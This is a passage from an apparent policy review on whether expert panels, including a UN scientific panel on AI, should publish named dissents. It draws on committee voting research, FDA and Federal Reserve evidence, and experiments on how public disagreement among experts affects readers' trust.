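### A proposal to let governments add footnotes

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out more detailed rules in April 2025, before the panel existed. It suggested dividing the work between scientists and governments, with each group handling disagreement in its own way.

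| Body | Members | How it would decide | How it could record disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council | 40 governments | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority | Any government could add a dissenting footnote |
| Expert Committee | 15–20 scientists and other experts without direct ties to industry or government | Consensus on the annual report | The text would include "all credible positions" |
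| Industry council and civil society council | Companies; campaign groups and other organisations | Unanimity, for footnotes | A footnote, if every member of that council agreed |

The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of its 40 governments, agreed to amend it. A government that disliked a sentence but couldn't persuade enough others to change it could add a footnote on its own. Morse and colleagues compare these footnotes to reservations in international law, which let a country join a treaty while declaring that it doesn't accept a particular paragraph.

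The main advantage is speed, because no single government could hold up the report. India and Saudi Arabia think one government can do so at the IPCC. Morse and colleagues considered this speed essential for a panel that has to report every year on a fast-changing technology. They also thought governments would pay more attention to a report they had been able to influence.

This would give the right to dissent by name to governments and companies, which is a drawback for readers who want to know what scientists think. If 27 governments voted to soften a finding about the dangers of AI, the other 13 could object in footnotes, but the experts who wrote the original sentence could not, even if all of them thought the new one was false. Footnotes from companies would probably be rare, because a large AI developer and a small firm that competes with it would have to agree on every word, and any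 one company could block an objection from all the others.

The General Assembly appointed 40 individuals instead of electing 40 governments, so there is no council of governments to add the footnotes that Morse and colleagues had in mind.

The panel could still adopt Morse and colleagues' rule for the experts, which is to include every credible position. They argue that this would make it easier for a committee to agree on one report, since members wouldn't have to give up their views to sign it, and would show readers how uncertain the science is. But they don't define "credible". If a majority of the panel decided which positions qualified, a member with an unpopular view would need her opponents' permission to include it, much as an IPCC author does now.

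## Does being named change what experts say and how they vote?

A panel that allows signed dissents may still receive none, because members may keep quiet if they think being named will harm them. Most of the research on this comes from economists, who have studied committees that set interest rates or vote on new drugs. Their results depend a lot on whether outsiders see the discussion or just the votes, and on whether members hear each other's votes before casting their own.

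### Why experts close ranks

Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, built a mathematical model of a two-member committee that decides, on the public's behalf, whether to go ahead with a risky project. Each member has private evidence about whether the project is good. This evidence is always right if the member is competent and no better than a coin toss if not, but members don't know whether they are competent. They want to make a good decision, but they also want outsiders to think they are competent. Outsiders never find out whether the decision was right.

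Suppose half of all experts are competent. Of 16 such two-member committees, on average four have two competent members, eight have one, and four have none. The members always agree if both are competent, and agree half the time if at least one is guessing.

| Committee | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both members competent (4) | 4 | 0 |
| One member competent (8) | 4 | 4 |
| Neither member competent (4) | 2 | 2 |
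| Share of members who are competent | 12 of 20 (60%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

An outsider who learns that two members disagreed should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50% to 33%. One of them may well have been right, but she can't tell which. Both members, including the one who got his way, look better if they hide the disagreement. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who described the rule there as "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public".

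Even when members keep quiet about their disagreements, outsiders can learn something from the decision. If the committee approves a project only when both members favour it, an approval shows that they agreed, while a rejection may mean that they didn't. In the example, outsiders who saw only the decision would put a member's chance of being competent at 60% after an approval and about 45% after a rejection. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes approve a project that they ought to reject.

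The weakest assumption is that competent experts always agree. It implies that at least one of Radford and Rossi was incompetent, but the radiation data didn't settle their dispute. Visser and Swank also acknowledge that some people gain from dissenting. An academic adviser may want to look like an independent thinker, and a group's representative may want to show that he voted as the group wished.

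Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the model on 282 people in Rotterdam, most of them economics or business students. Pairs of participants discussed a project in private and made a decision. In two versions of the game, they then told four evaluators how confident they were in their decision. The evaluators' ratings affected the pairs' pay in only one of these versions. In that version, 71% of the statements that evaluators saw were "very confident", compared with 28% in the other.

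The evaluators gave less weight to "very confident" when they knew that ratings affected pay, but it still earned a member about 22 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an expression of doubt. In private chats, participants almost never misreported their evidence to each other.

Contrary to the prediction about distorted decisions, pairs with conflicting evidence approved the project about as often whether or not ratings affected their pay. The experiment therefore supports the idea that experts exaggerate their confidence in public, but not that they make worse decisions to look united.

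### When published votes encourage dissent

In Visser and Swank's model, members choose what to reveal. Levy's *Decision making in committees* (2007) instead compares committees with secret votes to those with public votes. In her model, members know their own ability but can't talk before they vote.

If the votes are secret, outsiders judge every member by the group's decision. Levy finds that members then lean towards whatever outcome was already favoured. For example, if a reform needs more than a simple majority, members vote against it more often, which makes it even harder to pass. Publishing the votes removes this effect and makes the committee more likely to accept reforms.

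When votes are public, an expert who is sure of her evidence may want to vote against expectations, because she will look impressive if she turns out to be right. She would get no credit if the vote were secret. But public voting might also lead a less able colleague to copy her and dissent just to look clever.

Levy finds that a secret committee can make better decisions than an open one if it uses the right voting rule. A companion article, Levy's *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (2007), discusses the worry that members of open committees start hiding their private views.

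The two models differ partly because they make different assumptions about what experts know and whether they can talk to each other. A panel on AI risk resembles Visser and Swank's committee in both respects, since its members talk for months and can't be sure how good their own judgment is. Decades may also pass before anyone can check a forecast about losing control of AI, so a member who dissents and is right may wait a long time for credit.

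### Naming experts but not their conflicts of interest

A panel could also publish each expert's conclusion without disclosing which experts have financial ties or other commitments that favour one answer. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) model a panel whose members are each biased toward one answer in this way. The members submit signed, sealed answers to a yes-or-no question without talking to each other, and the truth eventually comes out. An auditor who knows everyone's bias can then publish each member's bias, only the number of members who lean each way, or nothing about bias.

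Naming each member's bias gives experts the weakest incentive to follow evidence that goes against it. If readers know that an expert consulted for a drug's maker, they will attribute her favourable report to that tie, so they won't think much less of her ability if the drug fails.

Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate how much an expert's reputation gains from reporting against her bias when almost nobody does so. On very large panels, publishing the count produces five times the gain that naming each bias does, and publishing nothing produces four times. Publishing the count does better than secrecy only on panels of ten or more. On a panel of 40, the size of the UN's AI panel, their formula gives an incentive about 19% stronger with the count published than under secrecy, and nearly five times as strong as under naming.

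If experts behaved the same way under both systems, a reader with the signed answers and the count could learn as much about the truth as a reader who knew every member's bias. This counts against Tucker and colleagues' proposal that the UN panel publish each member's interests. But readers might still want that information to check whether members' views match their interests.

An AI panel probably could not use the count anyway. Lukyanov and Salakhov point out that the count protects nobody if outsiders can infer each person's bias from public affiliations, and anyone can look up where a prominent AI researcher has worked. Their result is also purely theoretical, and experts on a real panel talk to each other before reaching a conclusion.

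### An experiment with coloured jars

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested the effect of publicity in an experiment with 132 students in Zurich. In each group of three, two voters tried to work out whether a hidden jar was red or blue, and an observer judged how well informed they were. Each voter had a one-in-four chance of learning the colour for certain. Otherwise, the voter saw one ball from the jar, and because only 11 of the 20 balls matched the jar's colour, relying on that ball was barely better than guessing.

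The voters could compare what they knew in a 90-second chat. The group's answer was red only if both voted red, and blue otherwise. Voters earned more if the observer thought they were probably well informed, and nothing extra for a correct answer.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28% | 26% | 27% |
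| The decision and each vote | 16% | 46% | 31% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 16% | 51% | 33% |

When observers could see individual votes, voters became reluctant to change their minds. Switching sides in front of the observer would have revealed that a voter was the less informed of the two. The reluctance was clearest when the jar was red, one voter knew it, and the other had drawn a blue ball. The second voter only had to follow the first. These groups never made a mistake when the observer saw only the decision, but they were wrong 23% of the time when the observer saw the votes and 45% when the observer also saw the discussion.

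Publishing only the votes did nearly as much harm as publishing everything. Fehrler and Hughes had expected it to do no harm, because voters could still settle their differences in private.

The overall increase in errors, from 27% to 33%, could be due to chance, but the kind of error clearly changed. Voters who stuck to their first impressions rarely reached the unanimous vote that red required, so they did worse when the jar was red and better when it was blue. This might suit a regulator that worries more about approving a bad drug than about rejecting a good one.

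These voters disagreed more openly when they were being watched, whereas Visser and Swank expect experts to hide their disagreements. The voters' disagreement was less informative, though, because some were voting for a colour they no longer thought was correct.

### Herding on FDA committees

In 2007, the FDA switched its advisers from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. It published their names and votes both before and after the switch, so studies of the change show how hearing colleagues' votes first affects experts' own votes, but not what being named does by itself.

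Some members felt the pressure of going first. In 1999 the chair of one committee started a vote on the painkiller Vioxx with a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Members were unanimous on 48% of questions when they voted in turn and 29% later, when they voted simultaneously. Because nobody can observe how a member would have voted alone, the researchers used a statistical model. They estimated how often members agree when they can't copy each other from the simultaneous votes, and how often members did copy from the order of the votes taken in turn.

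Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of members were willing to let earlier votes sway them, and that 9% of the votes cast in turn resulted from herding, or about one vote on an 11-member committee. Many willing members never cast a herd vote because their colleagues' votes agreed with what they already thought. They also found temporary members more easily swayed than regular ones, at 55% compared with 38%.

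*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, found a similar fall in unanimity, from 45% to 26%, but attributed most of it to better discussions. After the voting method changed, members could no longer wait for the vote to find out what their colleagues thought, so they had to ask beforehand. They directed more of their questions to each other, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. Once the researchers accounted for the wider discussion, the voting method had no clear effect of its own on unanimity.

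They also found that drugs which committees recommended under the new system were less likely to be withdrawn later or to receive a serious safety warning. The voting method may not be the only cause, because the FDA changed other rules too. Urfalino and Costa mention that around the same time, it became harder for experts with financial ties to get permission to serve.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found the opposite pattern on a committee on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005, where members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. However, the study included only votes that had a minority, so it left out any votes in which herding led everyone to agree.

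### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The committee that sets US interest rates is better evidence on naming, because the public gained access to transcripts of its meetings in 1993. Members' votes were already public. Most members knew that the Federal Reserve taped their discussions, but not that it kept the tapes. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve released the old transcripts and began publishing new ones with a five-year delay.

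The committee consists of governors, who work in Washington, and presidents of the regional reserve banks. The economist Ellen Meade coded what members said and how they voted before and after the change. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used her data to compare 32 meetings from each period.

| Disagreements with the chairman's proposal | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
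|---|---|---|
| Governors, in discussion | 17 | 5 |
| Governors, in the vote | 16 | 2 |
| Regional presidents, in discussion | 31 | 22 |
| Regional presidents, in the vote | 19 | 11 |

Even before 1993, members often kept their disagreements out of the official vote. On 27 occasions in the first period, a member argued against the proposal and then voted for it.

There are two main explanations for the fall in dissent. Meade and David Stasavage argued that publicity encouraged members to side with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, who stated his preference first. Swank and colleagues think that members moved their arguments to meetings without transcripts, as Greenspan had warned Congress they would. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later said that the governors met on the Monday before each official meeting for "a serious exchange of ideas", and that the official meeting the next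 day consisted of "prepackaged presentations".

The regional presidents weren't at the Monday meetings, and their dissents fell much less than the governors'. This supports the second explanation, though several governors were also replaced during these years, and the new ones may have agreed with Greenspan more. Easier economic conditions are a less likely cause, because by Swank and colleagues' measure the committee faced more unexpected turns after 1993 than before.

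Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used computers to analyse the language of the transcripts. According to Fehrler and Hughes, an early version of that study found that discussions became more scripted after 1993 and that younger members began to speak more like the chairman. In the version published in 2018, Hansen, McMahon and Prat also found that less experienced members seemed better prepared, and concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the extra conformity. So even if publicity reduced dissent at the Federal Reserve, it may not have made the discussions worse overall.

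### From a vote to a text

An AI panel can appear united more easily than a committee that takes yes-or-no votes, where every member has to choose a side. An FDA committee spends a day on a handful of questions, and the Federal Reserve's committee chooses an interest rate. An AI panel spends months on hundreds of sentences, and a member who dislikes one can ask for a vaguer word, which the chair may well accept to avoid conflict.

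Drafting for months also changes whose opinion matters to a panel member. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, distinguish a member's reputation among her colleagues from her reputation with the public. Colleagues hear what she says in meetings, whereas outsiders may see only the result. If she disagrees about a chapter for six months, her colleagues will know whether or not the panel prints her name. Leaving out names therefore protects her from journalists and politicians, but not from colleagues, some of whom may later review her grant applications.

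The Federal Reserve's experience is most relevant to Tucker and colleagues' proposal that the UN panel publish records of its deliberations. If those records named the speakers, members might well read out prepared statements and do their real arguing elsewhere, which would be especially easy for a panel that works mostly online. Delaying publication might not prevent this, since the Federal Reserve published its transcripts after a five-year delay and members still changed how they spoke.

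Of these findings, herding probably carries over best, because it doesn't require a vote. Members who hear an eminent co-chair's estimate before giving their own could be swayed by it, much as FDA advisers who voted late were swayed by earlier votes. The results for temporary FDA members suggest that newcomers would be the most susceptible.

### Published lists of climate scientists

A named dissent can also affect a researcher outside the committee. In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), William Anderegg and three colleagues sorted 1,372 climate researchers by whether they were convinced that humans were warming the planet. They found that 97–98% of the researchers who published most on climate were convinced, and that the unconvinced group had much less expertise on average, as measured by publications and citations.

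They classified people mainly by the public statements they had signed, but also counted contributors to the IPCC's 2007 report on physical science as convinced. This was a reasonable guess about the central finding, but it assigned an opinion to scientists who had only worked on the report. A contributor who seriously doubted part of it had no signed dissent to show this.

The paper reported only totals, but co-author Jim Prall kept a web page that listed researchers by name. Critics such as Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who writes about climate policy, called the exercise a blacklist. They worried that editors, employers or funders could use it to avoid people because of their views, and that young scientists would keep their doubts to themselves.

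A similar argument began in 2019, when Alexander Petersen and two colleagues compared 386 prominent "contrarians" with 386 expert climate scientists. They wanted to show that journalists were giving too much attention to people with little scientific authority, and they found that the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles. But their list of contrarians grouped academic climate scientists with politicians and business people. Judith Curry, a climate scientist on the list, objected strongly.

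It is unclear whether anyone lost a job or a grant because of either list. The objection about categories is easier to assess and applies to any published list of dissenters. Curry accepts that humans have warmed the climate but disputes how much and how confidently scientists can say so, which a label like "contrarian" doesn't convey. A dissenter who writes her own statement can specify what she rejects, though she can't stop others from shortening it.

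### Pressure on AI researchers

AI researchers face an additional pressure because many of the people who know the most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company, and that Google had acted responsibly. His case suggests that employees may hold back even if nobody has told them to.

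OpenAI's pressure was more explicit. In May 2024, journalists reported that it had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the reports, OpenAI said it would release former employees from these terms.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies not to punish staff who raised concerns about risk. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

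These cases show that employment can affect what AI researchers are willing to say in public, but none involved an advisory report. They also all involve people worried about the risks, so they don't show whether sceptics face similar pressure, for example from colleagues or funders who consider the risks urgent. Government officials on an advisory panel may face a different kind of pressure, since a minister could treat an official's personal dissent as the country's position.

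### Naming the debate, the vote or the volunteers

If a panel publishes who said what during its discussions, members are publicly linked to opinions they might have dropped an hour later. The jar experiment and the Federal Reserve's transcripts both suggest that members respond by being more careful about what they say. A panel can avoid most of this caution by keeping its discussions private and publishing only final positions.

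Publishing only final positions can still cause the problem. Voters in the jar experiment clung to their first impressions even when the observer saw only their votes. But the experiment rewarded them only for looking well informed, while FDA advisers also care about patients and often disagree even with their names on the record. Naming everyone also helps dissenters because they don't have to draw attention to themselves to have their names listed with the others.

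The International AI Safety Report's differing-view notes, by contrast, require dissenters to volunteer. In Visser and Swank's model of this situation, members usually keep quiet, which may help explain why the notes have been so rare.

Letting dissenters choose whether to be named protects those with the most to lose, but the dissents published under a name then come disproportionately from people who risk less by dissenting, such as tenured professors and those who have already resigned. If the open letter of June 2024 had accepted only named signatures, it might have lost six of its 13 signatories, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI.

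## Does published dissent weaken an assessment's authority with readers?

Expert bodies often keep disagreements out of their reports because they expect readers to trust a divided panel less. In experiments, readers who learn that experts disagree become less sure that there is a consensus and, on average, slightly less inclined to accept the conclusion, but they seem to trust the experts about as much as before. Most of these experiments tested vote counts, anonymous quotations or general statements that experts disagree, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a panel prints a dissenter's name.

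### What people expect disagreement to do

Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 3,367 people in early 2017. Respondents included climate scientists, climate policy experts and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, as well as Irish undergraduates and American university alumni as educated non-experts. In one question, they rated their agreement that publicising disagreement among experts reduces public trust in science, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

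The undergraduates averaged 4.8 and the climate scientists 4.6, so both groups leaned towards yes. The averages for the policy experts, alumni and astrophysicists didn't differ clearly from the neutral answer of 4.

These answers are predictions about other people. A climate scientist who has seen opponents quote a minor dispute out of context has good reason to worry about publicity, but she may not know how a typical reader reacts.

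The non-experts' answers about themselves were more reassuring. They thought there was a fair amount of disagreement in climate science, clearly more than the climate scientists did, yet they rated their own trust in climate scientists at about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, only slightly below their trust in other scientists. People can evidently believe that experts disagree and still trust them. However, the survey can't show whether they would have trusted climate scientists more if they had heard of fewer disputes, and graduates who answer a university's survey may think better of scientists than most people do.

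Researchers measure the effect by showing some people a message that mentions disagreement and others a message that doesn't, then comparing their answers. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles on disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty. Messages about disagreement made attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on how credible people found the message or its source. A shift of that size would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 45th.

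In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, the effect was too small to detect. The analysis covered uncertainty in general, so it is weaker evidence about open disagreement.

Perceived authority therefore includes at least trust in the panel and belief in its conclusion, and dissent may affect the two differently. A panel could keep its readers' trust while persuading fewer of them that its conclusion is right. That might be the correct response, since readers should usually be less sure of a finding that three of twelve members reject than of one that all twelve accept.

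### Is disagreement worse than other kinds of uncertainty?

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 papers, with nearly 39,000 participants, by the kind of uncertainty that readers saw:

- a gap in knowledge, such as "more research is still needed"
- a number with a range or a probability, such as 7–15 cm
- a reminder that any scientific finding may change
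- disagreement among experts or between studies

Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. The results for gaps in knowledge were mixed, and few researchers had tested the general reminder. Disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects, and Gustafson and Rice concluded that it never had a positive one. Their table contains a possible exception, a 2006 study of electromagnetic fields in which people who read about scientific disagreement rated the state of scientific knowledge higher.

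The table lists 29 papers that tested disagreement, and the review counts 17 of them as finding a negative effect. But the review counts an effect as negative even if readers only came to think that scientists were less certain or agreed less, and in at least five of the 17 papers this was the only negative effect. Readers who conclude from a report of disagreement that experts disagree have understood the report, so it would be odd to treat this as damage unless the report exaggerated the disagreement.

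Guo and colleagues found that ranges and probabilities had a slightly negative effect on attitudes too, of 0.15 standard deviations. The contrast between disagreement and other kinds of uncertainty therefore looks less clear than it did in 2020.

The topic also matters. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, compared all four kinds of uncertainty in one experiment with about 2,200 Americans. Only disagreement had detectable negative effects, and only when people read about climate change rather than dangerous machinery or labels on genetically modified food.

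When members' estimates differ, a panel can sometimes publish the range as its estimate, or say that its members disagree and explain why. Readers might take the range as ordinary scientific caution but the stated disagreement as a quarrel, even though the facts are the same. In the earlier example of ten members whose estimates ran from 1% to 30%, however, the range could mislead readers if half the members chose 1% and half chose 30%, because it suggests a moderate view that no member holds.

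### How small a minority do readers notice?

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) ran a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*. They varied the share of scientists said to agree about an environmental problem, using figures such as 60%, 80% and 98%, and asked people whether they supported a policy to address it. Even a modest sceptical minority reduced support and made people doubt that the problem existed.

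Support was highest among people who learned nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume almost all scientists agree unless told otherwise. This would explain why a large majority doesn't impress people much, since 80% agreement is lower than someone who had imagined 99% expected.

If that is correct, a panel that publishes a vote of 32–8 may persuade fewer people than one that publishes no vote. But the second panel would benefit from a false assumption that leaves readers more confident in the finding than the panel's own members are.

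The assumption that published dissent weakens an assessment's authority may also hold less well for AI. Newspapers have covered the dispute between Hinton and LeCun for years. A reader who already knows about it has less to learn from a dissent, so the dissent should do less to change her mind. But many readers won't have heard of either man, so nobody can be sure without testing it.

Johnson (2018), in *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, tested many more splits. About 2,600 Americans read a mock article about a dispute, on a subject such as dietary salt or dark matter, in which the scientists divided in one of 13 ways, from 100–0 to 0–100. The split only indirectly influenced how much agreement people thought there was, and it had less influence on their views about the subject or about science.

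Johnson's experiment suggests that readers can read a vote count without losing faith in scientists. Its result is also closer to the smaller effects in Guo and colleagues' analysis than Aklin and Urpelainen's stark conclusion is. One possible reason is that few Americans have strong feelings about dark matter, and the article didn't ask them to support a policy that might cost them money.

### One quotation from each side

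News reports rarely give a panel's full vote with each member's reasons. A journalist with space for two quotations may well choose one member of the majority and one dissenter. This can create false balance, in which a small minority's view seems to have about as much expert support as the majority's.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that publishing the exact numbers next to the quotations is not a complete remedy. He used the real answers of a panel of leading American economists, who regularly say whether they agree with a statement about economic policy and can add a comment. Each of his 393 participants saw one statement, with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

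| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers overall | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

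For the first two statements, people who saw the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for the last two statements, on which the economists were divided. The comments therefore made it harder to tell a near-consensus from an open dispute.

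The effect was fairly small. The way the comments blurred the difference between the two kinds of issue accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. But Koehler's participants had the exact percentages on the same screen, which is more information than most newspaper readers get.

The result is more striking because neither dissenting comment contradicts the majority very much. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." The one who disagreed about the carbon tax objected that neither policy would work well enough. Readers seem to have noticed mainly that someone disagreed, although a careful reader could have concluded from the comments that the economists agreed even more than the percentages suggested.

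Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews, in which people saw how many critics had liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about a film and then estimated its average score. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. These readers were worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.6 in the third, which asked people to rate each excerpt first so that they would pay attention to it. In that experiment, people who had read the contrasting excerpts for ten films also thought that critics in general agreed less, by about one standard deviation.

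This last result gives panels a reason to worry about the cumulative effect of dissents. A single footnote might do little harm, but a body that printed an opposing view next to every finding could lead readers to think its members agree on almost nothing.

Koehler always paired the dissenter with a member of the majority, so his experiments can't show what a dissent does on its own. Unlike the two comments in his experiments, a signed minority report may fill two pages after a majority report of 200, and a reader can see from the layout that most of the committee disagreed with it. His experiments are closer to what readers see when a journalist reduces each report to one quotation.

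Some ways of presenting scientific agreement seem to work better than others. Koehler cites an experiment on vaccines and autism by Graham Dixon and colleagues, in which figures on scientific agreement did more to correct false balance when accompanied by a photograph of scientists from the majority. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* reports that people gave less weight to those who denied climate change after reading a statement that emphasised the broad consensus on it. Two further climate experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review found that warning people in advance about misleading arguments could stop apparent disagreement from affecting how much consensus they perceived.

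### Bias, incompetence or a hard question?

How much a dissent weakens a panel's authority probably depends on why readers think the experts disagree. Readers may respect the panel for admitting that the data are incomplete, but they may distrust everyone involved if they think one side has taken money from industry.

Beebe and colleagues asked people to rate how important various reasons were in keeping disagreements alive, from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). The astrophysicists answered about cosmic rays, and everyone else answered about climate change.

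| Reason for disagreement | Climate scientists | Undergraduates | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Financial incentives | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Some experts are less well informed | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| The issues are very complex | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| The data are very uncertain | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The non-experts thought ideology and money mattered more than complexity or uncertain data. The astrophysicists, whose subject has little political or commercial importance, thought the reverse about their own field. Climate scientists rated all five reasons for disagreement about equally. They may know more than outsiders about why their colleagues disagree, but they also have an interest in thinking well of them.

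In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (2017), Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people with weaker numerical and reasoning skills tended to blame expert disagreement on incompetence, while those with stronger skills were more likely to think that experts disagree because the world is complex and unpredictable. Some readers may therefore take a published dissent as a sign that the problem is hard, and others as a sign that the panel is incompetent.

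These findings support publishing reasons with a dissent. If a panel publishes only a 9–3 vote, readers have to guess why it split, and many will think of politics or money. If the three dissenters explain that the trial was too small, readers at least have another explanation to consider. On an AI panel, researchers' ties to AI companies would make suspicion about money hard to avoid.

### What split court decisions suggest

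The closest thing to a test of how a published minority report affects readers is research on how the public reacts to split US Supreme Court rulings.

In *Courting the Public* (2009), James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott gave people descriptions of Supreme Court decisions that differed in the size of the majority and in whether the Court had followed precedent. The paper reports that participants were more willing to agree with and accept a unanimous decision than a narrowly divided one, even when they disliked the outcome for political reasons. This supports the traditional view among judges that a court gains authority by ruling unanimously.

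Michael Salamone's *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014) found that on prominent issues, the size of the majority made little difference to whether people accepted a ruling, presumably because they had already made up their minds. On less prominent issues, a dissent could make a ruling more acceptable to people who opposed it. Salamone's explanation is that a dissent shows the losing side that someone on the Court understood its arguments and took them seriously.

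Some of the evidence on science is consistent with this. Gustafson and Rice report that Aklin and Urpelainen found a stronger consensus increased support for environmental policy only among people who already trusted scientists. It reduced support among people who didn't, possibly because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people trust an admission of uncertainty less when the evidence supports what they already believe. Someone worried about AI might dislike a footnote that casts doubt on a warning, while a sceptic might trust the report more because of it.

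An average effect close to zero could therefore hide two opposite reactions. If a panel wants to persuade people who distrust it, their reaction may matter more than the average.

The comparison with courts has limits. A court has to settle a dispute between two sides, and everyone expects one to lose. Many legal disagreements are also partly about values, so a reader can find both the majority and the dissent reasonable. A reader who believes that a scientific question has one right answer may be less willing to do so when a scientific panel disagrees. The Supreme Court's rulings also take effect despite any dissent, whereas a scientific panel can usually only persuade.

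### No experiment has isolated the name

The experiments on scientific disagreement described above varied either how many experts disagreed or whether readers saw a comment from one of them. Koehler showed economists as anonymous silhouettes. The court experiments varied the size of the majority, not whether readers knew which justices had dissented.

To test how naming a dissenter affects readers, researchers would have to show people a dissent with and without the name, keeping the vote count and reasons the same. They would also need to compare an obscure name with a famous one. No published experiment appears to have done this for an assessment of AI risk, and general research on disagreement among AI experts can't answer the question unless it separates the effect of the name from the effect of the disagreement.

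The closest result comes from the climate experiments that Northwestern University describes, in which false balance affected readers in much the same way whatever the source of the contrarian view. This suggests that the opposing view matters more than who holds it, but describing a type of source is different from naming a Nobel laureate whom readers may have seen on television.

Naming a dissenter could lead readers to give the dissent more weight or less. A name could make the dissent more vivid, and Koehler notes that individual cases usually influence people more than statistics do, so one famous dissenter might outweigh 39 colleagues in readers' minds. But readers could also look up the dissenter and find that she works in another field or has consulted for a company with a stake in the answer. They might then give her view less weight than if the report had said only that "one member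 disagreed".

### The Energy Department's five authors

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked its five authors, all known for criticising mainstream conclusions about climate change. They were the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick.

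The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that the warming might do less economic damage than most people believe, and that very aggressive policies to prevent it could do more harm than good. On the day the report came out, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

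On a broadly chosen committee, these five would probably have written a minority report. Readers would have seen their arguments next to the majority's and could have counted how many members signed each report. Wright instead gave them a committee of their own, so their report looked like an official assessment on which all the experts agreed. The five names were public, but an ordinary reader couldn't tell from them how unusual the group's views were among climate scientists.

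More than 85 other scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply of over 400 pages in early September. Some researchers cited in the five authors' report said it misrepresented their work. Two weeks after the reply, the National Academies published a study they had funded themselves. Its committee concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was now "beyond scientific dispute". The committee assessed the evidence itself and didn't rebut the five authors point by point, so readers who wanted a direct answer to a particular argument had to look in the scientists' reply.

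Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which critics of the FDA's expert panels also cite. The Act requires committees to hold open meetings and to have a fair balance of viewpoints among their members. The department disbanded the group in September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up and running the group.

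The ruling was about procedure, so it doesn't show that any of the five authors' claims were wrong. The EPA still withdrew its 2009 finding the following month, relying mainly on legal arguments rather than on the science.

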